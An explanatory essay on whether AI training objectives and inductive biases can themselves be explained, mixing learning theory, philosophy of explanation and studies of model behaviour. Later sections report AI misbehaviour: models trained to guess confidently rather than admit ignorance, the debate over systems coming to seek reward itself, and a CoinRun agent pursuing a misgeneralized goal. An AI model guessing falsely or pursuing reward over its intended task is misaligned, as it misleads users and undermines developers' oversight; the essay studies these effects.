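# Can the training objectives and inductive biases of AI systems be explained?

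## How training shapes a system's behaviour

The training objective of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the quantity that training adjusts the system to lower or raise. Its inductive bias is whatever makes the learning process arrive at one generalisation rather than another when both fit the training data. Researchers usually explain a trained system's behaviour by citing its objective, its inductive bias and its training data. The question is whether the objective and bias can themselves be explained, or whether they are what philosophers call primitive, meaning that explanations of the system's behaviour have to start with them. Answering it requires some philosophy, some mathematics of learning, and a rough knowledge of how training works.

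### Weights, data and objective

In machine learning, a model is a function that takes an input, such as a picture or a piece of text, and returns an output. The function contains adjustable numbers called weights (or parameters), and changing them usually changes the function. Theorists write the function as f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is the set of all the weights.

Most current AI is built on neural networks, which consist of many small processing units arranged in layers. The strengths of the connections between units are called weights. Each layer transforms the numbers it receives from the layer before. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an image model whose first layers might detect edges and simple shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. The model learns these features during training, without programmers specifying them.

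Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list four components that characterise a deep learning system, meaning one built on a network with many layers:

- The architecture is the form of the function: which units connect to which, and what operations they perform. It fixes the range of functions that the network can compute.
- The data are a set of examples, in the simplest case pairs of an input and the right output for it.
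- The objective is a number that measures how well the network does on the data. Where lower is better, the number is a loss; where higher is better, it is a reward.
- The learning rule is the procedure that changes the weights. It comes with a set of initial weights, usually random, and with settings such as the size of each change. Practitioners call the procedure the optimiser.

### One training step

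Most optimisers are versions of gradient descent. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry for each weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η × gradient of the loss at θ(old)

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that the developer picks.

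A model with one weight, f(x; w) = wx, illustrates the arithmetic of gradient descent. Suppose the training data is a single example, the input 2 with the right answer 6, and the weight starts at 1. The model returns 2, which is 4 too low, so the squared-error loss is 16. The gradient is −16, so increasing the weight would lower the loss. With a learning rate of 0.05, the first step adds 0.8 to the weight. The model then returns 3.6, and the loss is 5.76. A second step takes the weight to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07, and further steps bring the weight closer to 3, where the loss is zero.

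Training a large network follows the same procedure but adjusts billions of weights at once, normally using a small batch of examples at each step. Simon and colleagues stress that an experimenter can record every weight, gradient and loss value along the way. They think a theory of deep learning is hard to develop because architecture, data, objective and learning rule interact in complex ways, and because no one has yet found a simple description of the data. A full log of a training run would give a complete causal history of the final weights, but someone who read all of it might still not know why the network answers a new question as it does.

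### What the data and the objective leave open

Developers train a model to perform well on inputs that were not in its training data. This ability is called generalisation, and a low loss on the training data does not guarantee it.

Suppose the training data are the inputs 0, 1 and 2, each with an output equal to the input. The line y = x passes through all three points. So does the curve y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2), because the added term is zero at each of these inputs. Any loss that measures only the errors on these points is zero for both, but at the input 3 the line gives 3 and the curve gives 9. Multiplying the added term by any constant c gives a function that still passes through the three points, and its value at 3 is 3 + 6c, which can be any number. Since the data and the objective do not determine the output at 3, any answer a learning program gives there depends on something else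 in the program.

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the standard definition of inductive bias in a 1980 paper on the need for biases in learning. *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (Gordon and desJardins, 1995) quotes his definition as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another ..." "Bias" here does not imply prejudice or error. Gordon and desJardins widen the term to cover every factor that influences the choice of hypothesis, including consistency with the data. Mitchell's narrower sense is more useful here because the objective already accounts for the pull towards consistency, and the open question is what else influences the choice of hypothesis.

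In one illustration, a learner must work out which blocks stay put on a table. It has seen a small blue cube stay put and a small red sphere roll off. If its bias favours size and colour, it may conclude that small blue blocks are stable and small red ones are not. If its bias allows only shape, it will conclude that cubes are stable and spheres are not. Both hypotheses fit the two examples, but they predict different outcomes for a small blue sphere. The second is right because shape is what matters, but the examples could not have shown that.

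### Restriction and preference

A restriction bias works by ruling functions out. Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* describes a program that predicts whether a user will read an article from four yes-or-no features of the article. The program may consider only rules that join conditions with "and". After seeing 5 of the 16 possible combinations of features, it can make predictions about some of the others. For instance, it predicts that the user will skip an article about music that has nothing to do with crime, although it has never seen one. If the user does read such an article, however, no permitted rule fits the data and the method fails.

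A preference bias ranks the possible functions without excluding any. The textbook's example is the learning of decision trees, which are branching series of questions. A decision tree can represent any rule over yes-or-no features, but the usual methods favour small trees. According to the textbook, a learner without either kind of bias cannot generalise. Other theorists have proved this claim.

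Either sort would settle the case of the three points. A program that can represent only straight lines has to return the line. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reaches nearly the same result by preference. He lets the program use polynomials of very high order, that is, sums of terms in x, x², x³ and so on, and adds a penalty to the loss that grows steeply with the order of the term. In his formula the penalty is the sum of γʲ × wⱼ² over all terms, where wⱼ is the weight on the j-th power of x and γ is a number above 1. With γ = 10, the straight line costs 10 and the bent curve of the example costs 1,990. (Strictly, the cheapest curve of this family that passes through the three points bends very slightly and gives 2.94 at the input 3, because the penalty also charges a little for slope.)

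The same choice arises in the design of networks. An engineer can build a convolutional network, a design for images, by starting from a network in which every unit of one layer connects to every unit of the next, removing the long-range connections, and forcing the rest to use the same weights at every position in the picture. Shifting the picture then shifts the response correspondingly, apart from small artefacts. These changes restrict the network, but Wilson points out that one could instead keep all the connections and only penalise departures from the convolutional pattern.

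Wilson thinks that restrictions are unnecessary and probably undesirable, since reality may fit them only roughly. *Decision Tree Learning*, a set of university lecture notes, gives the same general advice. Wilson's evidence includes a test on three curve-fitting problems of different complexity. A penalised polynomial of order 15 did as well as or better than both a polynomial of order 2 and an unpenalised one of order 15, at every training set size. This is persuasive evidence for flexible models, but the result depends on the penalty suiting the problems. Wilson also gives a counterexample from a standard 2006 textbook by Christopher Bishop, which concluded that polynomials of intermediate order are best. He attributes that conclusion to a preference that treated all orders alike. Both cases used polynomials, but different preferences among them led to different conclusions.

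The polynomial example used an explicit penalty, but a large network's architecture and learning rule can each create a preference without one. Gordon and desJardins distinguish representational bias, which defines the hypotheses a learner can express, from procedural bias, which determines the order in which it searches through them. A network's architecture is mainly a source of representational bias and its optimiser mainly a source of procedural bias, though the two can interact.

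### How developers train a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its architecture is usually a transformer, a design in which a mechanism called attention weighs how much each part of the input matters to the rest. Training begins with pre-training, in which the model receives text and must predict each token from those before it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, writes the objective as the average over the training texts of

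log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + log P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …

where each P is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. Training raises this sum; with a minus sign in front, the same quantity is a loss. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds about 0.69 to the loss, and a token to which it gave one in a hundred adds about 4.6. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The product is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal about language and the world but does not reliably follow instructions.

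Many developers now follow pre-training with a stage called mid-training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as further training on selected text, typically 100 to 500 billion tokens, with a heavy share of mathematics, science and code. The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from demonstrations of good answers to instructions. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* that pre-training, mid-training and supervised fine-tuning all minimise the same loss on different data.

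In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, each answer receives a reward, and training raises the average reward. The reward may come from human preferences between answers or, in tasks that allow it, such as mathematics and programming, from an automatic check. Song and colleagues argue that this change of objective is less fundamental than it looks. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, certain forms of reinforcement learning amount to fitting the model, with the old loss, to its own correct answers. The same change can then be described as a change of objective or as a change of data. This equivalence is algebraic and covers only suitable reward objectives, but it is a reason not to treat the objective and the data as wholly separate causes of what a model does.

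The makers of the newest models confirm little more than the outline of their training, so outsiders know the kinds of objective in use but seldom the exact rewards. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic stated on its Transparency Hub that Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 were pre-trained on large and diverse datasets. It said that "substantial" post-training followed, to produce an effective assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution.

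Inductive bias can also come from earlier training. Fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained weights, which affect how the model generalises from new examples, so by Mitchell's definition they are part of the inductive bias of fine-tuning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* cites the OctoThinker study, in which the same reinforcement learning recipe greatly improved the reasoning of Qwen models but failed on Llama models. The guide attributes the difference to the text used in earlier training, which contained a lot of worked reasoning in Qwen's case, and rules out size and architecture.

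In a case like this, pre-training explains the bias. But pre-training had its own objective and bias, and that bias came from an architecture, an optimiser and a set of random initial weights. Gordon and desJardins described programs that search for a good bias while they learn, but such a search needs its own bias, which they called a meta-bias. They knew of no program with more than three such levels. So even if the objective, the data and the inductive bias explain what a system does, the objective and the inductive bias still need an explanation.

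## What it means for a starting point to be explained or primitive

Calling an objective or an inductive bias primitive might mean that a particular theory does not explain it, that nobody has explained it yet, or that it has no explanation at all. Evidence for one of these claims is rarely evidence for the others.

### Senses of "primitive"

Every theory takes something as given. Some neuroscientists propose to understand neural networks, and perhaps brains, by starting from the objective, the learning rule and the architecture instead of the trained weights. These three ingredients are shorter to describe, since a programmer can write under a hundred lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects, whereas the trained network has millions of weights. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020), a review, presents the proposal as a compact way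 to describe a network, on the view that the network's particular computations emerge from the three ingredients.

The review also points out that the dataset is not compact. A description of how vision works might have to include all of ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. With brains, it is also hard to identify the objective. *Beyond the reducing valve*, a paper on altered states of consciousness, cites a large comparison in which networks with very different architectures and objectives predicted the brain's visual representations about equally well. A network's success at prediction therefore does not show which objective the brain has, if it has one. AI developers know the training objective because they wrote it into the code.

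Starting from the weights can also be useful. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) describes a network that Gonçalves and Welchman trained to judge the relative depth of objects from pairs of images, one for each eye. They traced the strength and sign of its weights and found that it mostly used negative weights to suppress false matches between the two images, where one might have expected positive weights that pick out the true matches. Knowing that the objective was to judge depth would not have revealed this strategy.

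In this sense, then, "primitive" is relative to a theory. The laws of thermodynamics are starting points in thermodynamics, but statistical mechanics explains them.

Calling something unexplained describes the current state of knowledge, which a discovery can change. Guigon (2015) mentions in *A Universe of Explanations* that physicists judged the big bang theory superior to the steady state theory because it explained the cosmic microwave background. A steady-state theorist who had called the radiation inexplicable would have been wrong, because it was inexplicable only within their own theory.

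A brute fact has no explanation, known or unknown. Guigon adds that people who call a fact brute often mean only that it lacks one kind of explanation. A philosopher may hold that the resemblance between red things has no metaphysical explanation and still accept that physics explains it. Likewise, a developer's choice of objective could have ordinary causes but no good reason behind it.

Some facts may not call for an explanation. The philosopher Shamik Dasgupta calls these autonomous, and his main examples are facts about what it is to be a certain thing. It would be odd to ask why the squared-error loss squares the error, since a loss that did not would be a different loss, but it is reasonable to ask why a developer used it. The line between autonomous facts and other facts is controversial, as Builes notes in *Humean Rationalism*, but few people would count a particular network's objective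 or bias as autonomous.

### Origin, success and justification

"Why does this network have this bias?" can be a request for quite different information:

- The origin question asks what caused a system to have its objective or bias.
- The success question asks why that objective or bias leads to good results on real tasks.
- The justification question asks what reason there is to rely on it in new cases.

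Suppose a network estimates the temperature between hourly readings and is biased toward smooth functions, whose output changes gradually. The readings are 10 degrees at 9:00 and 12 degrees at 10:00. The developer has added a penalty to the loss, equal to the sum of the squared changes from each half-hour to the next. An estimate of 11 degrees for 9:30 gives a penalty of 1² + 1² = 2, while an estimate of 15 gives 5² + 3² = 34. The network returns 11, the estimate with the lowest penalty.

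The penalty answers the origin question, but it does not explain why 11 is close to the real temperature, if it is. The explanation for that is that air and ground take time to warm up and cool down.

If the same network is given readings from a heater's switch, 0 for off at 9:00 and 1 for on at 10:00, it returns 0.5 for 9:30, a state the switch never has. The bias has the same origin as before, but it no longer succeeds. Conversely, if another developer got the same preference from the architecture, without any penalty, the bias would have a different origin, but the explanation of its success with temperatures would be the same.

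Justification is a further matter. Suppose the network has done well at a hundred weather stations. An engineer who has no idea why may still have a reason to trust it at the next one. An engineer who does know why needs some reason to think that the next station is like the others, and has less of one if it stands beside an air vent. Success can also come without justification. A developer who picked the penalty by tossing a coin and got good results was lucky. (Where the reasons for relying on a bias run out is a problem in its own right.)

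The same goes for objectives. A company might train its model to predict the next token because text is cheap. That would explain why the company chose that objective, but not why a model trained on it is useful.

### The regress argument

If nothing explains the objective and the bias, it can seem that nothing explains the behaviour either. The argument runs as follows:

1. A system's behaviour rests on its objective and its inductive bias.
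2. The objective and the inductive bias are unexplained.
3. Whatever rests on something unexplained is itself unexplained.
4. Therefore, the system's behaviour is unexplained.

The argument works only if "unexplained" keeps the same meaning throughout. If it means "not explained by this theory", another theory may explain the objective and the bias. If it means "not yet explained by anyone", the conclusion is only that people do not know everything about AI systems. The conclusion is alarming only if "unexplained" means "brute", or having no explanation at all, and then someone has to show that the objective and the bias are brute. This seems unlikely for objectives, since developers choose them and choices have causes.

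An explanation can also succeed when it rests on something unexplained. A plumber can explain a burst pipe by saying that the water in it froze, even if neither the plumber nor any meteorologist knows why the night was so cold. The water did freeze, and that is why the pipe burst. An explanation has to cite something true that bears on the outcome in the right way, but it doesn't have to include why that thing is true. If only explained things could explain, every explanation would need another behind it, and nobody with finite knowledge could explain anything.

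The philosopher Bob Hale's distinction between transmissive and non-transmissive explanations helps to locate the mistake. *Infinite Regress Arguments*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the distinction. An explanation of why one thing has a feature is transmissive if it relies on a second thing's having the same feature. It is non-transmissive if it cites a second thing but doesn't rely on that thing's having the feature, even if it does. Hale's example of a transmissive explanation is a proof that derives one necessary truth from another. A truth that could have been false can also follow from a premise, so the proof shows that its conclusion is necessary only if the premise is necessary.

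The smoothness penalty yields an estimate of 11 whether the developer thought hard about it, copied it from a textbook or typed it by accident. Whether the penalty has an explanation therefore plays no part in producing the estimate. Yet the regress argument relies on the assumption that having an explanation passes from the bias to the behaviour, as necessity passes from premise to conclusion.

The regress argument has more force against the justification of a bias than against its use in explaining behaviour. If an engineer trusts the smooth estimate only because temperatures change gradually, and has no reason to believe that they do, the trust looks unfounded. Reasons seem to transfer their own justification to the beliefs they support. The philosopher Peter Klein disputes this. In his view, one proposition can be a reason for another simply because it makes the other more probable. The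 reason must itself be justified, but that justification is not part of what makes it a reason. Klein may be right about what a reason is, but an engineer deciding whether to trust a network also needs to know whether the reason is true.

### Explanation and intervention

We need a test for whether a bias explains an outcome. The philosopher James Woodward proposed that X explains Y if intervening on X would change Y. An intervention changes X without affecting Y by any other route.

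The condition about other routes matters in a standard example from *The PSR and the Nature of Explanation* (Blado, 2024). An employer has a favourite employee, Dominic, and a least favourite, Johnny. If she had fired Dominic, she would already have fired Johnny. Yet Dominic's position need not be part of why Johnny lost his job. Johnny may simply have made too many mistakes. Woodward's test gives the right result, because Johnny would be unaffected if a payroll error removed Dominic and nothing else changed.

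In machine learning, researchers can often run the test. They keep the data, architecture and initial weights the same, change the smoothness penalty and retrain the network. If the new penalty favours keeping the last reading until the next one arrives, the estimate for 9:30 falls from 11 to 10. The penalty is then part of the explanation of the estimate, wherever the penalty came from.

The simple version of the test fails when there is a backup cause. Blado describes a man who falls from a ten-storey building and is shot dead on the way down. The shot explains his death, but he would have died without it. Similarly, a network may have both a smoothness penalty and an architecture that favours smooth functions. Removing the penalty might change nothing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the penalty had no effect. The usual remedy is to hold the backup fixed, here by repeating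 the experiment with an architecture that does not favour smoothness.

### The principle of sufficient reason

Some philosophers accept the principle of sufficient reason, which holds that every fact has an explanation, so no fact is brute. If they are right, the objective and the bias have explanations too, and the regress argument cannot start from the claim that they are brute. But according to Builes, the orthodox view is that explanation always has to stop somewhere.

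Guigon defends the principle partly by appeal to ordinary practice. People who ask a meaningful why-question assume that it has an answer, even if they may never know it, and science has done well on the same assumption. He also endorses Michael Della Rocca's challenge that anyone who accepts some brute facts should have a principled account of which facts may be brute, since in most cases nobody would accept that a fact is brute. For example, a researcher who called a network's bias brute would have to explain why its errors could not be called brute too.

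Peter van Inwagen's objection to the principle concerns contingent truths, which are truths that could have been false. Blado sets it out in numbered steps, and a shorter version is:

1. Let C be the conjunction of all contingent truths. C is itself contingent.
2. If every fact has an explanation, some truth q explains C.
3. No necessary truth explains a contingent one, so q is contingent.
4. Since q is a contingent truth, it is one of the parts of C.
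5. Whatever explains a conjunction explains each of its parts, so q explains itself.
6. No contingent truth explains itself, so the principle is false.

The usual reason for step 3 is that whatever follows from a necessary truth is necessary. Keeping the principle by giving up the assumption that there are contingent truths would mean accepting that nothing could have been otherwise.

Defenders of the principle have mostly replied either that a necessary truth can explain a contingent one or that there is no conjunction of all contingent truths. Blado instead argues against the claim that whatever explains a conjunction explains each of its parts. Suppose Bob's smoking explains why he has cancer and is in pain, although the pain comes from a fall off a trampoline. Then his smoking explains the conjunction without explaining the pain. The example is not very convincing, because a natural reply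 is that his smoking explains only the cancer, and therefore doesn't explain the conjunction.

Guigon gives defenders of the principle a better reason to reject the claim that whatever explains a conjunction explains its parts. If two truths, r and s, explain everything between them but neither does so alone, then there is a truth p that r does not explain and a truth t that s does not explain. Either r or s must explain the conjunction "p and t". By the claim about conjunctions, r would then explain p or s would explain t, and both are ruled out. So if two truths explain everything between them, one of them must explain everything alone, including itself. The argument generalises to any finite number of explainers. Guigon thinks nothing explains itself, so he keeps the principle and rejects the claim about conjunctions.

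The principle that every fact has an explanation must also apply to itself. Builes suggests that only its instances explain it: this fact has an explanation, so does that one, and there are no other facts. In the same way, the heights of individual people explain why all humans are under nine feet tall. He grants some force to the objection that, if no deeper reason makes facts explicable, past success at explaining some facts may be poor evidence that the rest have explanations. This would undermine one motive for believing the principle.

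Van Inwagen's argument concerns one enormous conjunction of facts, and each part of that conjunction might still be explained by another part. So even if he is right, his argument does not show that any ordinary fact is brute, and a researcher cannot cite it as a reason to stop asking why networks tend to learn smooth functions.

### Three shapes of regress

A series of explanations that keeps citing further things can come to a stop, go on forever or return to where it began.

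The best argument for a stopping point is that something has to supply what the rest of the series passes on. *Infinite Regress Arguments* illustrates this with a bag of sugar that Anne borrows from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi. If the chain is finite, Anne's sugar came from the last lender, who now has one bag fewer. If the chain never ends, Anne has gained a bag but nobody has lost one. Critics such as Ricki Bliss reply that a stopping point has the same problem, since the last item also lacks an explanation. This reply fails if the last item is autonomous, but a training objective is hardly autonomous.

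Bliss and Graham Priest defend endless chains by separating the explanation of each member from the explanation of the whole. Priest imagines an endless line of objects, each of which becomes active only if the one before it is active. If all of them are active, each object's predecessor explains why it is active. But this doesn't explain why they are all active, when they could equally well all have been passive. Whether this is a defect depends on whether someone wanted to explain why each object is active or why they all are.

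The philosopher Billon goes further and argues that an endless chain can explain the whole series. He starts with an example from Leibniz, in which scribes have always copied the *Elements of Geometry* from earlier copies. The chain explains why each book matches the one before, but not why the books are copies of the *Elements* rather than the Bible. He then replaces the scribes with people who each halve the difference between a plastic stick's length and a target length.

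Suppose the target is 10 centimetres and the amount of plastic keeps the length between 5 and 15. If the stick were now 10.1 centimetres long, it would have been 10.2 before the last adjustment, 10.4 before that, and 16.4 six adjustments ago, which is impossible. The same reasoning rules out every length except 10, so the adjusters' rule explains the length at every stage. Billon counts such a chain as complete because it leaves nothing unexplained except its laws. He proves that a uniform chain of this kind is complete if its rule shrinks distances by at least a fixed factor and the values stay within bounds. The scribes' rule doesn't shrink distances, because each scribe passes on the text unchanged.

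The contrast matters for networks even though training runs are finite. In the earlier example of a model with one weight, each step multiplied the distance between the weight and 3 by 0.6. Whether the weight starts at 1 or at 100, it ends up close to 3, so we can explain the result without explaining the starting weight.

A model with two weights can behave more like the scribes. Suppose its output is ax₁ + bx₂, and its only training example has both inputs equal to 1 and a correct output of 3. Gradient descent then changes a and b by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them never changes. Starting from a = 1 and b = 0, training approaches a = 2 and b = 1. Starting from a = 0 and b = 1, it approaches a = 1 and b = 2. Both models fit the example, but given the inputs 1 and 0, one returns about 2 and the other about 1, so a full explanation of these outputs has to include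 the starting weights.

Few people defend a circle in which A explains B and B explains A, but *Infinite Regress Arguments* describes a more plausible related view. The philosopher Laurence BonJour held that beliefs are justified as a system. The system is justified by how well its beliefs fit together, and each belief is justified by belonging to the system. Circular accounts can also be informative without explaining what makes something so. For example, an exchange rate relates the dollar and the pound to each other, but neither currency has its value because of the rate.

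Engineers sometimes explain their choices circularly, saying that they use an architecture because it works well with an objective, and the objective because it works well with the architecture. This is a fine description of how well the two fit together, but it doesn't fully explain where the choices came from, because one choice came first and had its own cause.

### What a deeper explanation adds

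If an explanation can succeed while its starting point is unexplained, there has to be some other reason to explain the starting point. One reason is economy, since explaining it can reduce the number of things we have to assume. The philosophers Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher held that science increases understanding through unification, which means accounting for many facts with few independent assumptions. Ross Cameron argues similarly against endless chains of dependence. Even if each member of such a chain has an explanation, he prefers a theory in which a few fundamental things explain all the rest, just as physicists would prefer a theory with one force to a theory with four if both explained the same phenomena.

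By this standard, explaining a bias is worthwhile if the explanation also covers other things. Suppose researchers find that ten networks prefer smooth functions. If they derive all ten preferences from one feature of the optimiser, they replace ten assumptions with one. If they attribute each preference to a separate "smoothness tendency", they still have ten assumptions. The philosopher Daniel Nolan makes a related point about the old suggestion that the Earth rests on a turtle, which rests on another turtle. Each extra turtle supports the one above it but makes the theory worse.

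The other benefit is range. Christopher Hitchcock and Woodward count one explanation as deeper than another if it still holds under a wider range of changes. For the temperature network, a shallow explanation of the 9:30 estimate is that the network returns the midpoint between the two readings. This rule correctly predicts that raising the 10:00 reading from 12 to 14 would raise the estimate to 12. It fails if the developer alters the penalty so that changes in the second half-hour count three times as much. For readings of 10 and 12, the estimate with the lowest penalty is then 11.5, but the midpoint rule still gives 11. An explanation in terms of the penalty predicts the estimate correctly in both cases.

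The shallow explanation remains correct alongside the deeper one as long as the penalty does not change. A weather forecaster may never need more than the midpoint rule, but a developer who plans to change the penalty needs the deeper explanation.

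## How far the training objective explains behaviour

Language models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of this to how developers score models. Many tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20 per cent chance of guessing right therefore earns 0.2 points on average if it guesses and none if it says it doesn't know. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests end up with models that guess.

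The general form of the explanation is that a system does B because B contributed to the score and training kept the weights that scored well. The explanation holds regardless of why the developers chose that score.

### Explanation by selection

Biologists explain traits in the same way. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Clark's nutcracker, which stores thousands of seeds each year and has to find them months later. In a 1989 experiment, nutcrackers did better at spatial memory tasks than scrub jays, a related species that depends much less on stored seeds. The likely explanation is that nutcrackers with good memories found more food and left more offspring.

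Natural selection needs a population whose members vary, whereas gradient descent usually works on a single network and calculates which small change to the weights would improve the score. "Kept the weights that scored well" is therefore shorthand for many small adjustments. But in both cases, we can explain a trait by its past effects. A nutcracker has a good memory because memory helped its ancestors find seeds, and a model guesses because guessing earned points during development.

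Selection explains a behaviour only if the behaviour itself raised the score, rather than something that accompanied it. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive. Hallucination also seems to have begun as a by-product. Kalai and colleagues argue that a model that has only been pre-trained will make false statements wherever it cannot distinguish them from facts. Those errors never raised its score, but training failed to remove them. Selection therefore explains why models keep guessing after the later stages of development, but not why they first made such errors.

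We can also apply Woodward's test here by considering whether intervening on the cause would change the effect. If tests deducted a point for each wrong answer, the model in the example would lose 0.6 points on average by guessing, so developers who tuned it for the new scoring should get a model that admits ignorance more often. Kalai and colleagues propose this kind of change to existing tests as a remedy. If models tuned for the new scoring guessed just as much as before, we would have good reason to doubt their explanation.

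### Reward as selector and reward as goal

Training can produce a behaviour because it scored well, even if the system is not trying to score well. Similarly, nutcrackers store seeds because doing so helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but as far as anyone knows, the birds do not do it because they want descendants.

The arithmetic of reinforcement learning shows why the two can come apart. A simple version changes the weights by this rule:

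θ(new) = θ(old) + η × R × gradient of log P(a)

Here a is the action the system took, P(a) is the probability it gave that action, and R is the reward that followed. Suppose a program can go left or right, and its probability of going left is 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), where w is its only weight. The weight starts at 0, so the probability starts at 50 per cent. The program goes left and gets a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 1, the weight rises to 0.5 and the probability of going left rises to about 62 per cent. The reward was used only to multiply the size of the change. The program did not receive it as an input and did not have to predict it. If the developer switched off the reward and stopped changing the weight, the program would still go left about 62 per cent of the time.

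In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that trained systems do not, in general, optimise for reward. For example, if a robot gets a reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its network's responses to rubbish and bins, because those responses were active when it succeeded. Every reward in training came with a piece of rubbish in the bin, so training selected for binned rubbish as strongly as for high reward. Selection for high reward therefore doesn't show that the robot must seek reward.

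Some theorems guarantee that a reinforcement learning algorithm will reach the behaviour with the highest possible reward, but they assume that the system keeps trying every action in every situation. A robot that has never tampered with its reward counter does not meet this assumption, and it has never received a reward for doing so.

*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum post, contrasts Turner's argument with the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The post calls for proofs or experiments that would show which algorithms these are. Gwern's view is most convincing for programs that plan. The game-playing program AlphaZero examines possible sequences of moves and favours those it predicts will win, which is also what its training rewarded. It is fair to say that such a program picks a move in order to score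 well.

Language models create a different difficulty for Turner's argument. The robot had no concept of reward when its training began, but a language model has already processed much text about reinforcement learning before its own starts. It may already produce reasoning such as "this answer will score well", and if that reasoning leads to rewarded answers, training will strengthen it.

*Two notions of a goal*, another forum post, distinguishes a target state, which a system steers towards, from a success metric, which determines how learning changes the system. Reward is a success metric by definition, but it is a target state only for some systems. Once the weights stop changing, only the target states guide behaviour. In a system that keeps learning while in use, as people do, both affect behaviour. Turner is therefore right that training a system on a reward does not by itself make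 reward its goal. Whether it becomes one depends on the algorithm and on what the network could already do when reinforcement learning began.

### Predicting a language model's errors

Selection explanations are easy to invent after the fact, because one can usually imagine how a behaviour would have helped. They are more convincing when they predict something new. McCoy and colleagues worked out which errors a language model should make, given that it learns to predict the next word of internet text. They predicted that a model would do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even in tasks where probability is irrelevant.

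One such task is the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. If the model knows the shift, each coded text has exactly one solution. By Bayes' rule, the most probable message given the code is the one with the highest value of

P(code | message) × P(message)

For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every wrong message, so the second makes no difference. But a network's estimates are rarely perfect. Suppose the first factor is 0.9 for the right message and 0.1 for a wrong one, but the wrong message is a common sentence and twenty times as probable as the right one. Multiplying the factors then favours the wrong message by 2 to 0.9. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a system trained to predict text should make the errors this calculation implies, not that models carry it out.

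"Embers of Autoregression" tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on eleven tasks, most of which a simple mechanical procedure can solve. The test sentences were 100 from a news site, less probable versions with unlikely words substituted, and still less probable versions with the word order shuffled. GPT-4 decoded a cipher correctly 51 per cent of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13 per cent when it was an improbable one. When it had to reverse a sequence of words, it scored 97 per cent for probable answers and 53 per cent for improbable ones.

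Both models also did much better with a shift of 13 places, which people use on internet forums to hide spoilers, than with a shift of 2. The two shifts are equally simple to apply, but a shift of 13 is about 60 times as common in internet text. Each model spelled over 99 per cent of 1,000 test words correctly, so poor spelling does not explain their errors.

These results support an explanation that combines the objective with the data. Next-word prediction explains why probability matters, but only the training text explains why a shift of 13 is easier than a shift of 2. A model trained on text full of shifts of 2 should show the opposite pattern. McCoy and colleagues tested only finished models, so their experiments do not separate the effects of the objective from those of the data.

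In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when developers add another objective. They tested o1, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to solve reasoning problems. It did far better than earlier models on rare tasks, forming acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9 per cent accuracy, against 100 per cent for first letters. But it used far more tokens for the second-letter acronyms, and its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. This is what one would expect if each objective has its own effect on behaviour. OpenAI has not published enough about o1's training to show which stage caused which effect.

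Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) found in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* that familiar text also misled later reasoning models. They took 97 well-known puzzles and changed each as little as possible so that the answer became obvious. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The chameleons can never all become the same colour, though proving it takes some ingenuity. In the easy version there are 15 purple and 15 yellow chameleons, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon.

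The models did well on the original puzzles but poorly on the easy versions, often because they repeated steps from the famous solution. For 64 of the puzzles, the researchers rewrote the easy version with a new setting, such as football fans instead of chameleons. Every model did better on the rewritten versions, so at least part of the failure came from memorising the originals. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

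In a newer experiment, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026, *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*) gave random strings of letters to three small models from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2 families, and measured how probable each model considered each of the 26 possible shifts in a shift cipher. The strings gave no reason to favour any shift, but each model had clear preferences, and these differed between models. The preferences may partly reflect how common certain numbers are in text, rather than how common certain ciphers are. All three models predict the next token, so this shared feature cannot explain why their preferences differ.

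### One reward, two goals

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. After 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, the program played well. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the program still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

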